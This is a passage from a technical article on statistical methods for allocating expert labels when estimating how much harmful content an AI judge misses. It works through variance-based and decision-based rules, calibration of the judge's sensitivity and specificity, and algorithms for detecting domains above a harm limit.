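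If a multivariate normal distribution approximates the joint posterior of all the cells' missed-harm rates, one label in cell c reduces the overall variance by

(w′Σe_c)² / (Σ_cc + σ_c²)

The symbols have the following meanings:

- w is the column of the cells' shares, and w′ is the same list written as a row.
- Σ is the posterior covariance matrix of the missed-harm rates. It has each cell's variance on the diagonal and the covariances between cells elsewhere.
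- e_c is a column with a 1 for cell c and zeros for all other cells. It picks out one column of Σ, so w′Σe_c is the covariance between the overall rate and the rate in cell c.
- Σ_cc is the posterior variance of the rate in cell c.
- σ_c² is the label noise, meaning how much a single verdict varies around the cell's true rate.

The numerator is large if learning about cell c also reveals a lot about the overall rate. The denominator is the total variance of the next label, which equals p(1 − p) when the verdict is either harmful or harmless. If the cells are uncorrelated, the formula reduces to the earlier one.

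Ma, Garnett and Schneider (2012), in *Submodularity in Batch Active Learning and Survey Problems on Gaussian Random Fields*, derived a version with equal weights and no label noise to estimate what proportion of the points in a network belong to a given class. They proved that repeatedly choosing the point with the largest reduction per unit cost achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible reduction. The proof assumes a model in which linked points resemble each other, so no correlation is negative. Their experiment, on a network of 1,711 researchers, tested a related rule for classifying each point, not the rule for estimating a proportion.

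Correlation can change which cell comes first. The next table omits cell B and shows the effect of varying the posterior correlation between everyday chat and laboratory questions. The results are again in units of 10⁻⁷.

| Correlation between A and C | Value of a label in A | Value of a label in C |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 | 0.43 |
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 6.7 |

Above a correlation of about 0.16, a label on a laboratory question (cell C) reduces uncertainty about the overall harm rate more than a label on everyday chat (cell A). Little is known about C, so one label there moves its estimate a long way and also moves the estimate for A, by less. At a correlation of 0.5, a change of 1 percentage point in the estimate for C moves the estimate for A by about 0.07 points in the same direction. Because chat makes up 80% of the passed outputs, this shifts the overall rate by 0.06 points,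 compared with only 0.02 points from C directly. A chat label gains much less from the correlation because C makes up such a small share of the passed outputs.

A correlation of 0.5 is unlikely, however, once chat has many labels of its own. The two cells are linked through the shared mean, and each estimate depends on that mean only as far as the cell borrows information. If the spread between cells is known, then in a normal approximation

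covariance of A and C = borrowed share of A × borrowed share of C × variance of the shared mean

As calculated earlier, chat borrows 7.5% of its information from other cells, medical advice 19% and laboratory questions 75%. With a flat prior on the shared mean, these shares imply a correlation of about 0.10 between A and C. The correlation would reach 0.5 if all three cells borrowed 75%, which could happen just after a very small pilot. Each new chat label lowers the correlation by making the estimate for A depend less on the shared mean. Adding cells also lowers it, because the shared mean can then be estimated more precisely.

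The variance rule may therefore favour small, poorly known cells at the start and large ones later. Its early choices rely on the model's assumption that the cells resemble one another. If laboratory questions are unusual, labels on them reveal little about chat, and an analyst who trusts the modelled correlation will put labels in the wrong place. A quick way to guard against this is to rerun the rule with a lower correlation and see whether its choice changes.

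### Calculating the rule from posterior draws

In practice nobody needs to work out the covariance matrix by hand, because the posterior draws contain everything the rule needs. *Active Bayesian Assessment for Black-Box Classifiers* (2020) scores a possible label by how much a given outcome would reduce uncertainty about a group's accuracy. The same idea works for the overall harm rate. For each cell, the analyst takes four steps:

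1. Average the cell's missed-harm rate over all draws. The result is the probability that the next label there will be harmful.
2. Assume that the label is harmful. Weight each draw by its missed-harm rate in the cell, because draws with a high rate made this outcome more likely. Calculate the variance of the overall harm rate with these weights.
3. Assume that the label is harmless. Weight each draw by one minus its missed-harm rate in the cell, and calculate the variance again.
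4. Average the two variances, using the probabilities of the two outcomes. Subtract the result from the current variance and divide by the cost of a label.

The cell with the highest result gets the next label. To value a label on a flagged output, the analyst uses the cell's harm rate among flagged outputs instead of its missed-harm rate. None of this requires refitting the model.

For a single label, the steps simplify to one formula:

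expected reduction = (covariance of the overall rate and the cell's rate)² / (p(1 − p))

The covariance comes directly from the draws, and p is the average from step 1. This is the same matrix formula, but here it holds for a posterior of any shape. The normal approximation matters only for later labels, because in a normal model the variance falls by the same amount whatever the label turns out to be. *Dirichlet Active Learning* points out this limitation in earlier methods based on normal distributions, which mainly spread the labelled points evenly over the data.

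For a batch of labels in one cell, the analyst simulates how many will be harmful and weights each draw by the probability of that result under that draw. With a large batch, a few draws get most of the weight, so fitting the model to simulated data is safer.

Random error in the draws also limits how precisely the rule can rank cells. With 4,000 independent draws, the calculated value for laboratory questions would have a standard error of more than 20%, because that cell contributes so little to the overall rate. An analyst should treat cells with similar values as tied.

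### Why a small pilot can mislead the rule

Neyman allocation needs the variance within each cell, which the analyst has to estimate from the labels collected so far. Plug-in greedy, the obvious approach, puts the sample variances into the formula and labels the cell with the largest calculated gain. It fails badly when harm is rare, because a cell whose pilot labels are all harmless has zero sample variance and therefore zero calculated gain, so it never gets another label. At a harm rate of 2%, two pilot labels are both harmless 96% of the time, and ten are all harmless 82% of the time.

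TS-Neyman, the algorithm from Morikawa and colleagues, avoids this problem by drawing variances at random. It starts with at least two labels in every stratum and keeps a posterior distribution for each stratum's variance. At each step it draws one plausible variance per stratum, calculates the gains from these draws, and takes the next label from the stratum with the largest gain. A stratum with few labels has a wide posterior and sometimes gets a high draw, so the algorithm continues to sample it. As labels accumulate, the draws settle near the true variances. Morikawa and colleagues prove that the allocation then converges to Neyman's.

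They compared the algorithm with an oracle, which is Neyman allocation using the true variances. One test simulated a model's errors in five strata, with error rates from 2% in the largest to 35% in the smallest. The other estimated how often a text classifier was wrong on CivilComments, a set of real online comments, which they divided into five strata by the classifier's confidence. The budgets ran from 100 to 2,000 labels. The table shows each method's mean squared error divided by the oracle's, so 1 means the method matched the oracle.

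| Method | Simulated errors | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|
| TS-Neyman | 0.99 to 1.14 | 0.90 to 1.08 |
| Equal numbers in every stratum | 1.36 to 1.49 | 1.01 to 1.21 |
| Pilot, then one fixed allocation | 3.8 to 37.9 | 1.3 to 15.7 |
| Plug-in greedy | 4.7 to 78.8 | 1.8 to 33.6 |

The values below 1 are probably simulation noise. On CivilComments, the plug-in methods fell further behind at every larger budget because they kept adding labels to the same strata, while the error from the others remained. With 2,000 labels, the oracle gave 703 to the stratum where the classifier was least confident, TS-Neyman gave it 695, and plug-in greedy gave it 1,506. Even labelling equal numbers in every stratum, which ignores the variances, was far better than relying on a tiny pilot to estimate them.

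A slightly larger pilot fixed the problem in two simulations with continuous outcomes, where plug-in greedy came within 2% of the oracle after five pilot labels per stratum. Rare harm is harder to handle because, at a harm rate of 1%, all five pilot labels will be harmless 95% of the time.

The variance rule avoids the worst of this weakness because the hierarchical model never estimates a variance of zero. Experts have found no harm in cell C, yet its posterior still has a mean of 5%. But if the pooled prior puts a cell's rate much too low, the rule still passes over that cell, and the analyst never gets the labels that would correct the mistake. The analyst could adapt TS-Neyman's remedy by sometimes calculating the gains from a single posterior draw instead of the average of all draws. TS-Neyman itself draws each stratum's variance independently, so labels from one stratum don't inform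 its estimates for the others.

### Dividing labels between sensitivity and specificity

The three-cell example assumes that experts have reviewed all flagged outputs. Many evaluations instead measure the judge's sensitivity and specificity on a separate calibration set and use the results in the Rogan–Gladen correction. The analyst has to decide how many harmful and how many harmless items to include in that set.

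Lee and colleagues, whose pilot of about ten items per type came up earlier, base their answer on the large-sample variance of the corrected estimate:

variance = [f(1 − f) / n + (1 − h)² × spec(1 − spec) / m₀ + h² × sens(1 − sens) / m₁] / J²

Here f is the flag rate among n judged outputs, h is the harm rate, and J is Youden's index. The calibration set has m₀ harmless and m₁ harmful items. When n is very large, the first term is close to zero, and the remaining uncertainty is about specificity and sensitivity.

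When the harm rate h is 2%, (1 − h)² is 0.96 and h² is 0.0004. An error in specificity matters far more than an error in sensitivity, because it affects the 98% of outputs that are harmless. For the judge with 82.5% sensitivity and 94.2% specificity, the variance of the estimated harm rate is smallest when experts label about 30 harmless items for every harmful one.

Lee and colleagues use a simpler expression, which they derive for a sensitivity and specificity close to 1:

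m₀ / m₁ = (1 / f − 1) × √[(1 − spec) / (1 − sens)]

For the same judge, the expression gives a ratio of about 7 to 1, because it uses the flag rate of 7.3%, which is well above the harm rate of 2%. With this ratio, the variance from calibration is only about 7% above its minimum, compared with 88% above it with equal numbers of labels.

In their simulations, the judge had 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, and the calibration set had 200 items. They ran 10,000 repetitions at each of 21 true rates between 0 and 1. The split calculated from the pilot gave shorter confidence intervals than an equal split.

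When harm is rare, even the best split can be a poor use of expert time. With 200 calibration items split this way, the corrected harm rate in this example has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points, larger than the harm rate itself. If experts instead labelled 200 randomly chosen outputs and the analyst ignored the judge, the standard error would be 1.0 point. Dividing the 200 labels between flagged and passed outputs by Neyman's rule would lower it to 0.6 points.

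Lee and colleagues similarly conclude that their method's advantage over human labels alone is greatest when the true rate is near 50%. They estimated the accuracy of seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. None was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to have a smaller variance than an estimate from human labels alone. On AlpacaEval, another benchmark of chatbot answers, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough. A judge is more useful for rare harm if experts label outputs from the traffic itself, because those labels directly measure both the harm rate and the judge's errors.

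When tests are scarce, epidemiologists face a related choice between testing a member of the public and testing a sample whose status they already know. Larremore, Fosdick and colleagues (2022) studied this trade-off in *Optimizing prevalence estimates for a novel pathogen*, using the Bayesian model from Gelman and Carpenter. In one example, 75 of 500 people tested positive. Increasing the validation tests from 100 to 200, with the same observed accuracy, narrowed the 95% interval for prevalence from 5.4–18.2% to 8.4–18.0%.

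They then looked for the best division of 1,000 tests, assuming a prevalence of 15%, a sensitivity of 93% and a specificity of 98%. About a third of the tests should go to validation, with at least twice as many on known negatives as on known positives. With an AI judge the trade-off nearly disappears, because the judge's verdicts cost so little that the whole expert budget can go to checking them. At low prevalence, more labels should still go to measuring specificity than sensitivity, which agrees with the formula from Lee and colleagues.

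### How much targeted labelling saves

In the three-cell example, dividing 20 labels roughly by traffic share achieved about 98% of the variance reduction possible with the best allocation. Tests on real human labels also suggest that proportional sampling is hard to beat by much, and that a poor attempt to improve on it can make results worse.

In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) simulated labelling on datasets that people had already fully labelled. They divided the items into ten groups by an AI judge's score and sampled each group in proportion to its size. In eight comparisons on human preferences, the mean squared error was 7% to 62% higher when they sampled without these groups.

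Next they moved labels towards the groups where the judge's probabilities implied the most variation. This is Neyman allocation with the judge's confidence in place of the true variance. They tested it on 19 systems that answer questions and cite evidence, with 250 labels each. Compared with proportional sampling, the error fell for 13 systems and rose for six, with changes ranging from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase.

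The judge's overconfidence caused the increase. In the highest-scoring group, the judge gave every answer a near-certain probability of being supported by the cited evidence, but people agreed for only 77% of them. Those probabilities implied that people's verdicts would barely vary, so the rule cut the group's labels from 25 to five. In the system with the largest improvement, people's verdicts didn't vary in the five lowest-scoring groups, so the rule could safely move labels elsewhere. Making the judge's probabilities more extreme raised the error in 26 of 27 configurations, and making them more moderate lowered it in 20.

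The variance rule uses expert verdicts to estimate how much a cell's labels vary, which protects it against this failure. But estimates from a pilot are noisy. Liu and colleagues also used pilot labels to adjust the allocation, while keeping it close to the one based on the judge's scores. Compared with using the scores alone, this lowered the error for 17 of the 19 question-answering systems but in only one of the eight preference comparisons. They recommend proportional sampling within score groups as the starting point.

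Targeting saves most when the judge is much more reliable in some parts of the traffic than in others. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, calculated the saving for two groups of items, using R², the share of the variation in human ratings that the judge's ratings predict. With an R² of 0.8 in one group and 0.1 in the other, sampling the groups at different rates required up to 12.9% fewer human ratings than sampling both at the same rate. With values of 0.6 and 0.3, the saving was barely 2%. Dividing the ratings badly between groups can add far more ratings than the best division saves. In an example with values of 0.8 and 0.3, the best design needed 94 human ratings, while a design that put most of its ratings in the group where the judge was already reliable needed 195 for the same precision.

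Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, apply Neyman's rule to the variation that the AI prediction leaves unexplained. Their policy estimates this variation as labels arrive. It uses an upper confidence bound, a deliberately high estimate that falls as a task gains labels, so that a task isn't neglected because its first few labels made the variation look small. In simulations with very uneven AI quality, the policy matched the error of an equal allocation with up to 22.7% fewer human labels. In a real survey of 68 questions and more than 2,000 people, the saving was at most 4.5%, although the unexplained variation differed tenfold between questions. Gains were larger in constructed scenarios where the tasks also differed in importance and label cost. Traffic shares often differ greatly between cells, but proportional sampling already accounts for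 them.

Other methods choose individual outputs within a cell. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (Ma and Candès, 2026) introduces OPAL, which gives every item a probability of being labelled based on how uncertain a predictive model is about it. OPAL learns how this probability should vary with uncertainty to minimise the variance of the final estimate. Ma and Candès tested it on chest X-rays by comparing how common an enlarged heart is in patients above and below 40. OPAL matched the precision of nearly three times as many randomly chosen labels used without predictions. Part of that gain comes from the predictions, but OPAL also did better than uniform sampling with the same predictions.

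Sampling in proportion to traffic is therefore a sensible default for the first round of labels. The variance rule becomes more useful once the posterior shows clear differences between cells. Under either approach, a small cell gets very few labels. Proportional sampling gives laboratory questions two labels in every hundred, and the variance rule, with independent cells, gives them none of the next 200. Morikawa and colleagues warn that optimising a single average can leave too few labels for low-weight groups that matter for safety, and they recommend a minimum number of labels for every stratum.

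## Choosing labels to catch a failing domain

A precise overall harm rate can hide a domain in which the model does badly. If the missed-harm rate for laboratory questions were 20% instead of the estimated 5%, the overall missed-harm rate in the three-cell example would rise by only 0.3 percentage points. The detection rule gives the next label to the cell where that label most reduces the risk of leaving a failing domain undetected. To apply the rule, an analyst needs a limit that separates failing domains from acceptable ones, and the probability that each cell is over that limit.

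### Setting the limit

In the example, a domain fails if its true missed-harm rate is above 10%. A real limit would probably be lower, especially for laboratory questions, but 10% keeps the numbers manageable.

The limit depends on how much harm people are willing to tolerate, so statistics can't supply it. *How to Choose a Threshold for an Evaluation Metric* (2024) recommends starting from stakeholders' risk preferences, then using statistical methods to find the matching score on a metric. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, likewise leave the tolerated failure rate to the user. Whoever chooses the limit should do so before the labels arrive, because afterwards it is easy to pick one that every domain passes.

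The developer could instead set a floor on the judge's sensitivity, for example 70%. The two criteria can give different results. Suppose 1% of outputs in a cell are harmful, and the judge has a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 94.2%. About 0.5% of the outputs it passes are harmful, so the cell is within the 10% limit, but the judge is below the floor. In a cell where 40% of outputs are harmful, a judge with the same specificity and 82.5% sensitivity is above the floor, but the cell exceeds the limit because 11% of the outputs it passes are harmful.

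A limit on missed harm applies to what users receive now, while a floor on sensitivity guards against a change in the traffic. For example, if the harm rate in the first cell rose from 1% to 20%, the cell's missed-harm rate would jump to about 12%. But checking the floor takes many more labels, because only harmful outputs provide information about sensitivity. The rest of this section uses the limit on missed harm.

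### The probability that a cell is over the limit

The exceedance probability is the posterior probability that a cell's rate is above the 10% limit. The analyst estimates it as the share of posterior draws in which the rate is above 10%. For a domain with several cells, the analyst first averages the cells' rates within each draw, weighting each cell by its share of passed outputs.

The Beta distributions in the example give exact answers:

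- everyday chat (cell A), Beta(2, 198): about 2 in 100 million
- medical advice (cell B), Beta(2, 78): 0.24%
- laboratory questions (cell C), Beta(1, 19): 13.5%, as calculated earlier

Small probabilities are hard to estimate from draws. With 4,000 draws, only nine or ten would put medical advice over the limit, and probably none would put chat over it. Small probabilities also add up when there are many cells. If 100 independent cells each had a 2% chance of being over the limit, there would be an 87% chance that at least one was.

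### Three versions of the detection rule

Three different rules claim to address the risk of an undetected failure:

1. Label the cell that is most likely to be over the limit.
2. Label the cell whose status is least settled, meaning that its exceedance probability is closest to 50%.
3. Label the cell where a label most reduces the expected loss from a wrong decision.

In the three-cell example, they agree on laboratory questions. Two cells added for this comparison show how they can differ. In cell D, tax advice, experts found 20 harmful outputs among 50, so the domain is already known to fail. In cell E, legal advice, many labels show that the missed-harm rate is almost exactly at the limit. The last column uses the costs explained below.

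| Cell | Posterior | Chance of being over 10% | Reduction in expected loss from one label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, everyday chat | Beta(2, 198) | almost 0 | 0 |
| B, medical advice | Beta(2, 78) | 0.24% | 0 |
| C, laboratory questions | Beta(1, 19) | 13.5% | 0.135 |
| D, tax advice | Beta(21, 31) | almost 100% | 0 |
| E, legal advice | Beta(40, 360) | 48% | 0 |

The first rule chooses tax advice and will keep choosing it, although more labels there would only confirm a known failure. The rule makes sense only if the analyst removes each domain from the list once the developer has acted on it.

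The second rule ignores tax advice but chooses legal advice. That cell's status is uncertain, but after 400 counts of evidence, one more label hardly changes the estimate. If its true rate is very close to 10%, the rule could use most of the label budget there, even though misclassifying a domain at 9.9% or 10.1% would matter little.

Only the third rule chooses laboratory questions, where a single label could still change what the developer does. This rule is the most useful when someone can say how serious each of the two possible mistakes would be.

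### The value of a label for a decision

Suppose the developer can leave a domain alone or restrict it, for instance by sending its answers to human reviewers. Leaving a failing domain alone costs 10, and restricting a sound one costs 2. Correct decisions cost nothing. If p is the probability that the domain is failing, the expected losses are

leave alone: 10p

restrict: 2(1 − p)

Restricting is better when p is above 2/12, or 16.7%. For laboratory questions, p is 13.5%, so the developer leaves them unrestricted for now, with an expected loss of 1.351.

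The next label there has a 5% chance of being harmful. There are two cases:

- **Harmful label.** The posterior becomes Beta(2, 19), and the chance of failure rises to 39.2%. Leaving the domain alone would now cost 3.92 on average, so the developer restricts it, at an expected loss of 1.22.
- **Harmless label.** The posterior becomes Beta(1, 20), and the chance of failure falls to 12.2%. The developer continues to leave the domain alone, at an expected loss of 1.22.

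The average over the two cases is 1.216. The label therefore lowers the expected loss by 1.351 − 1.216, or about 0.135.

All of this benefit comes from the harmful label. It saves 3.92 − 1.22 = 2.70 by changing the decision, and 5% of 2.70 is 0.135. The harmless label is reassuring but doesn't change what the developer does.

For medical advice, a harmful label would raise the chance of failure from 0.24% to 1.1%, and a harmless one would lower it slightly. Both chances are far below 16.7%, so neither result would change the decision and the label has no value.

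The same method works with draws from the full hierarchical model. The analyst reweights the draws once for a harmful label and once for a harmless one, as for the variance rule, but calculates the expected loss each time instead of the variance. Because the cells are linked, a label in one cell can change the decision about another, so the analyst should add up the expected losses for all cells.

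Letham, Guan and colleagues (2022), in *Look-Ahead Acquisition Functions for Bernoulli Level Set Estimation*, studied yes-or-no measurements of human perception, where the aim is to find which stimuli people detect with at least a given probability. One of their rules minimises the expected number of misclassified points, which is the third detection rule with both kinds of error weighted equally. Versions that counted a measurement's effect only at the measured point tended to choose points on the edge of the range. Counting its effect everywhere led to more useful choices near the detection boundary and more reliable performance.

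The result also depends on how bad each error is, because a single label on a laboratory question has value only if missing a failure is between about 1.6 and 7.2 times as bad as an unnecessary restriction. Below that range, the developer would leave the domain unrestricted even after a harmful label. Above it, the developer would already have restricted the domain, and one harmless label would not be enough to lift the restriction. If the loss from a missed failure were 20 instead of 10, for example, lifting the restriction would take four harmless labels in a row.

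The prior also affects the decision. Under the flat prior considered earlier, laboratory questions had a 53% chance of being over the limit, so the developer would restrict them immediately. The earlier check of varying the prior should therefore vary the costs as well. The costs here are also the same for every domain, so a failure in laboratory questions counts as much as one in everyday chat, despite the difference in traffic. This choice may be reasonable if a harmful laboratory answer can do much more damage.

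Feng and colleagues assume that the failure rate is at or above the limit, and certify the model only if the data let them reject this assumption. They control the chance of certifying an unsafe model, then try to reduce the chance of rejecting a safe one. Their test would not certify the model on laboratory questions, because five harmless labels in a row would occur 59% of the time even if the missed-harm rate were exactly 10%. Under the expected-loss rule, the developer leaves the same domain alone because the pooled prior makes failure fairly unlikely.

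### When one label is worth nothing

A rule that looks only one label ahead can stall. If the next 12 labels on laboratory questions are all harmless (a 61% chance), the posterior is Beta(1, 31) and the chance of failure is 3.8%. One harmful label would then raise it to 15.6%, just short of the 16.7% needed to change the decision. At that point a single label has no value in cells A, B and C, so the rule gives no basis for choosing between them.

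More labels would still be useful because the expected loss for laboratory questions is 0.38. Two or three harmful outputs in a batch could change the decision. The table shows the value of different batches for laboratory questions at this point.

| Labels in the batch | Reduction in expected loss | Reduction per label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.0020 |
| 5 | 0.027 | 0.0054 |
| 8 | 0.050 | 0.0062 |
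| 20 | 0.107 | 0.0053 |

The value per label rises at first and then falls, so a batch has to be valued as a whole. Adding up the values of single labels would give zero.

Decision theorists call this pattern an S-curve. *Additional readings on optimal learning and the knowledge gradient*, a guide to Warren Powell's work on collecting information, explains that information may have no effect until the amount collected passes a threshold. The knowledge gradient, which always takes the measurement with the highest immediate value, can then perform badly. The guide describes a modified rule, KG(*), that chooses the batch size with the highest average value per measurement. For laboratory questions after the 12 harmless labels, that batch size is eight.

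Frazier and Powell (2010), in *Paradoxes in Learning and the Marginal Value of Information*, found that when the aim is to choose the best of many alternatives that look identical, it is often better to ignore some completely than to divide the measurements equally. The same can happen with a limit. Suppose 50 cells all have the posterior Beta(1, 31), and there are 100 labels. Putting two labels in every cell would reduce the total expected loss by 0.20, while putting eight in each of 12 cells would reduce it by 0.60 and leave four labels unused.

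Some cells aren't worth labelling even when we look further ahead. In medical advice, it would take at least five harmful labels in a row to change the decision, so a batch of fewer than five is worth nothing. A batch of 20 is worth only about 0.0002, compared with 0.74 for the first 20 labels on laboratory questions. The zero for medical advice was therefore nearly right, unlike the misleading zero for laboratory questions after 12 harmless labels.

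The best possible plan takes every future label into account. Xie and Frazier (2013), in *Sequential Bayes-Optimal Policies for Multiple Comparisons with a Known Standard*, calculate such a plan for deciding which of several simulated systems exceed a known threshold. A poster on the same research, *Sequential Bayes-Optimal Policies for Multiple Comparisons with a Control*, uses it to find which of 625 combinations of ambulance placement and call rate allow a city to answer at least 70% of calls on time. Xie and Frazier report that the method is much more efficient than naive sampling. Their objective counts every correct classification equally, so an analyst who considers some errors worse than others would need to change it. For most label allocations, comparing a few batch sizes in each cell is simpler.

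### How many labels it takes to see a failure

If a cell's missed-harm rate is r, the chance that n randomly chosen passed outputs include at least one harmful one is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

Setting this to 95% gives the number of labels needed for a good chance of seeing any harm. The last column shows how many passed outputs experts would have to label to get that many laboratory questions if they sampled in proportion to traffic.

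| Missed-harm rate | Labels needed in the cell | Labels needed across all traffic |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | about 1,450 |
| 5% | 59 | about 2,950 |
| 1% | 299 | about 14,950 |

The number of labels needed is roughly three divided by the rate, so checking a strict limit takes many labels. Checking a small domain takes a very large number unless the labels are targeted.

If experts label 29 passed outputs in a cell and find none harmful, the missed-harm rate is probably below 10%. A rate of 10% or more would produce this result less than 5% of the time. The probability that the domain is sound also depends on the prior, so it isn't necessarily 95%. With 29 harmless labels on laboratory questions, including the five experts have already provided, the chance of a rate above 10% would be 1.1% under the pooled prior and 4.2% under a flat one, so the developer would leave the domain alone in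 either case.

A sample can also be clean when the judge misses a good deal of harm. With a missed-harm rate of 5%, 29 labels would all be harmless 23% of the time, and with a rate of 2%, 56% of the time. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, warns of a similar mistake in studies where people choose between two models' answers. If a pilot suggests that people prefer one model 56% of the time, it takes about 731 judgments to have a 90% chance of detecting the difference, so finding no difference after 500 is not evidence that the models are equally good.

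Three further conditions apply to the 95% figure:

- The outputs have to be a random sample of the cell's passed outputs. Choosing typical or easily understood questions could exclude exactly the ones that cause trouble.
- The experts have to recognise harm when they see it. If they notice only 80% of harmful outputs, checking for a rate of 10% takes 36 labels instead of 29.
- The analyst has to fix the number of labels in advance. Checking after every label and stopping at a convenient moment requires a sequential test, which allows for the repeated checks.

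Finding one harmful output doesn't prove that a domain is failing either. At a missed-harm rate of 1%, a sample of 29 labelled outputs would include at least one harmful output 25% of the time. If experts labelled 29 outputs on laboratory questions and found one harmful, the chance that the domain's missed-harm rate was above 10% would be 6.2% under the pooled prior, and the expected-loss rule would still leave the domain alone.

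The judge's flags can provide extra evidence without more expert labels, but only if its accuracy is well known. Feng and colleagues use the equation behind the Rogan–Gladen correction to convert a limit on the overall harm rate into a flag rate. They lower that flag rate to allow for uncertainty about the judge's accuracy, and certify the model only if its actual flag rate is below the lowered figure. For the classifier with 82.5% sensitivity and 94.2% specificity, a limit of 5% corresponds to a flag rate of 9.7%. But its validation set was small, so with 10,000 judged outputs and a 5% risk of wrongly certifying an unsafe model, the flag rate would have to be below about 6.5%, which corresponds to a harm rate of only 0.8%. A cell with a true harm rate of 3% is within the limit but would usually fail the test.

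Almost all of this safety margin comes from uncertainty about specificity. Feng and colleagues prove that their test is better than using the human labels alone only if the judge is accurate enough. The calculation also reuses one accuracy estimate across cells, which risks the bias described earlier.

### Algorithms for sorting cells around a limit

Researchers in other fields have studied how to find everything above a limit with as few measurements as possible. Their methods mostly follow the second detection rule, but also account for how much is left to learn.

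#### The straddle rule and level-set estimation

Bryan, Schneider and colleagues (2005), in *Active Learning For Identifying Function Threshold Boundaries*, wanted to know which combinations of seven cosmological parameters fit the observed microwave background radiation. Each combination took about three minutes to simulate. Their straddle rule chooses the point with the highest value of

1.96 × standard deviation − |mean − limit|

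A point scores highly if its estimate is near the limit and still uncertain. For the five cells above, the scores in percentage points are 4.3 for laboratory questions, 2.9 for legal advice, −4.1 for medical advice, −7.6 for chat and −17.2 for tax advice. The straddle rule therefore picks laboratory questions, as the expected-loss rule does, but doesn't require anyone to specify costs.

Bryan and colleagues compared several rules on known mathematical functions. The table gives the average number of measurements each rule needed to classify 99% of test points correctly for a function of two variables and 95% for a function of four.

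| Rule | Two variables | Four variables |
|---|---|---|
| Straddle | 106 | 1,265 |
| Chance of misclassification × standard deviation | 113 | 1,362 |
| Largest variance | 207 | 2,320 |
| Random choice | 617 | 6,254 |
| Least settled point | over 10,000 | 6,121 |

Choosing the least settled point did worst on the first function because it kept sampling one stretch of the boundary and missed the rest. Choosing the point with the largest variance sampled every region, including those far from the limit. The straddle rule needed about half as many measurements as the variance rule in both tests. The functions were smooth and measured almost without noise, so the savings for expert labels on separate cells could be quite different.

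Gotovos and colleagues (2013), in *Active Learning for Level Set Estimation*, added a stopping rule: stop once every point is classified as above or below the limit. Their algorithm gives every point a confidence interval and classifies a point when its whole interval lies on one side of the limit. An accuracy parameter relaxes this condition slightly, so that a point almost exactly at the limit doesn't stay unclassified forever. The next measurement goes to the unclassified point with the largest ambiguity, which is the distance from the limit to the nearer end of the interval.

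With intervals of 1.96 standard deviations, this is the straddle rule applied to the unclassified points. Chat and medical advice would immediately count as below the limit and tax advice as above it, leaving only laboratory questions and legal advice unclassified. But the intervals have to be wider to guarantee, with high probability, that all the classifications are right. For five cells and a 5% risk of error, the multiplier starts at about 3.2 instead of 1.96 and grows with each measurement.

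Later work has kept the basic idea. *Active Learning for Level Set Estimation Using Randomized Straddle Algorithms* (2024) drops the unclassified group and sorts every point by its posterior mean. *Active Level Set Estimation for Continuous Search Space with Theoretical Guarantee* (2024) warns that a rule of choosing the least settled point can get stuck on points extremely close to the limit, even where little uncertainty remains. Legal advice has this problem. *Efficient regime boundary detection in discontinuous simulation models* (2026) still lists level-set estimation among the available strategies.

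An analyst should adapt these methods before using them on rare harm. The interval for laboratory questions, 5% plus or minus 9.3 points, includes negative rates. Intervals computed from the posterior draws avoid this.

#### The thresholding bandit

In a bandit problem, named after slot machines, someone repeatedly chooses which of several "arms" to sample. Each cell is an arm here, and each label is one sample. Locatelli and his co-authors describe finding the best arms as a contest and finding all the arms above a threshold as an exam. Their algorithm, APT, which Locatelli, Gutzeit and Carpentier (2016) introduced in *An optimal algorithm for the Thresholding Bandit Problem*, takes one sample from every arm and then always chooses the arm with the smallest value of

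√(number of labels) × (|average − limit| + tolerance)

The tolerance is the margin around the limit within which a mistake doesn't matter. The index is small for an arm that has few labels or an average close to the limit. It needs no estimate of the variance and no fixed budget. Every arm can have its own limit, so a developer could set a stricter one for laboratory questions than for chat.

The algorithm's choice among the five cells depends heavily on the tolerance. If the posterior counts stand in for the number of labels, a tolerance of 1 percentage point gives an index of 0.20 for legal advice and 0.27 for laboratory questions. The algorithm would choose legal advice, and could give it more than 300 further labels before moving to another cell. With a tolerance of 2 points, the indices are 0.40 and 0.31, and the algorithm would choose laboratory questions immediately.

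Locatelli and colleagues prove that, apart from constant factors, no algorithm can do much better at classifying every arm correctly. In the ideal allocation, each arm's number of labels is inversely proportional to the square of its distance from the limit (including the tolerance), regardless of its share of traffic. If the estimated rates in the three-cell example were correct and the tolerance were zero, laboratory questions would get 57% of the labels, medical advice 25% and chat 18%.

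This objective counts a single misclassified domain as a complete failure, which encourages the algorithm to use many labels on the hardest one. *Thresholding Bandit with Optimal Aggregate Regret* (Tao, Blanco and colleagues, 2019) instead minimises the expected number of misclassified domains. This suits a developer with many domains better, because one borderline domain counts as at most one mistake. But both methods treat a missed failure and an unnecessary restriction as equally bad.

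#### Testing whether any domain fails

Sometimes, such as before a release, we only need to know whether any domain is failing. Kaufmann, Koolen and Garivier (2018), in *Sequential Test for the Lowest Mean*, study how to test whether the lowest of several averages is below a threshold. With the direction reversed, the same test can check whether the highest missed-harm rate is above the limit.

They show that the ideal allocation depends on whether any domain is failing. If one is, all labels should go to the worst domain, because proving that it fails settles the question. If none is, every domain needs labels, and those closest to the limit need the most.

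In the example, their formula shows that finding a bad failure takes far fewer labels than showing that there is none. Suppose the true missed-harm rates are 1%, 2.5% and 5%. Any method that is wrong at most 5% of the time needs at least 257 labels on average to establish that no domain's rate is over 10%, and about 62% of those labels should go to laboratory questions. If the rate for laboratory questions were 20% instead, the minimum needed to establish that a domain is over 10% would be about 60 labels.

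Nobody knows in advance which case applies, so Kaufmann and colleagues propose Murphy sampling, which always assumes that at least one domain is failing. Each round draws one plausible set of rates from the part of the posterior where that assumption holds, and the next label goes to the worst domain in that draw. They prove that the method's allocation approaches the ideal one in both cases.

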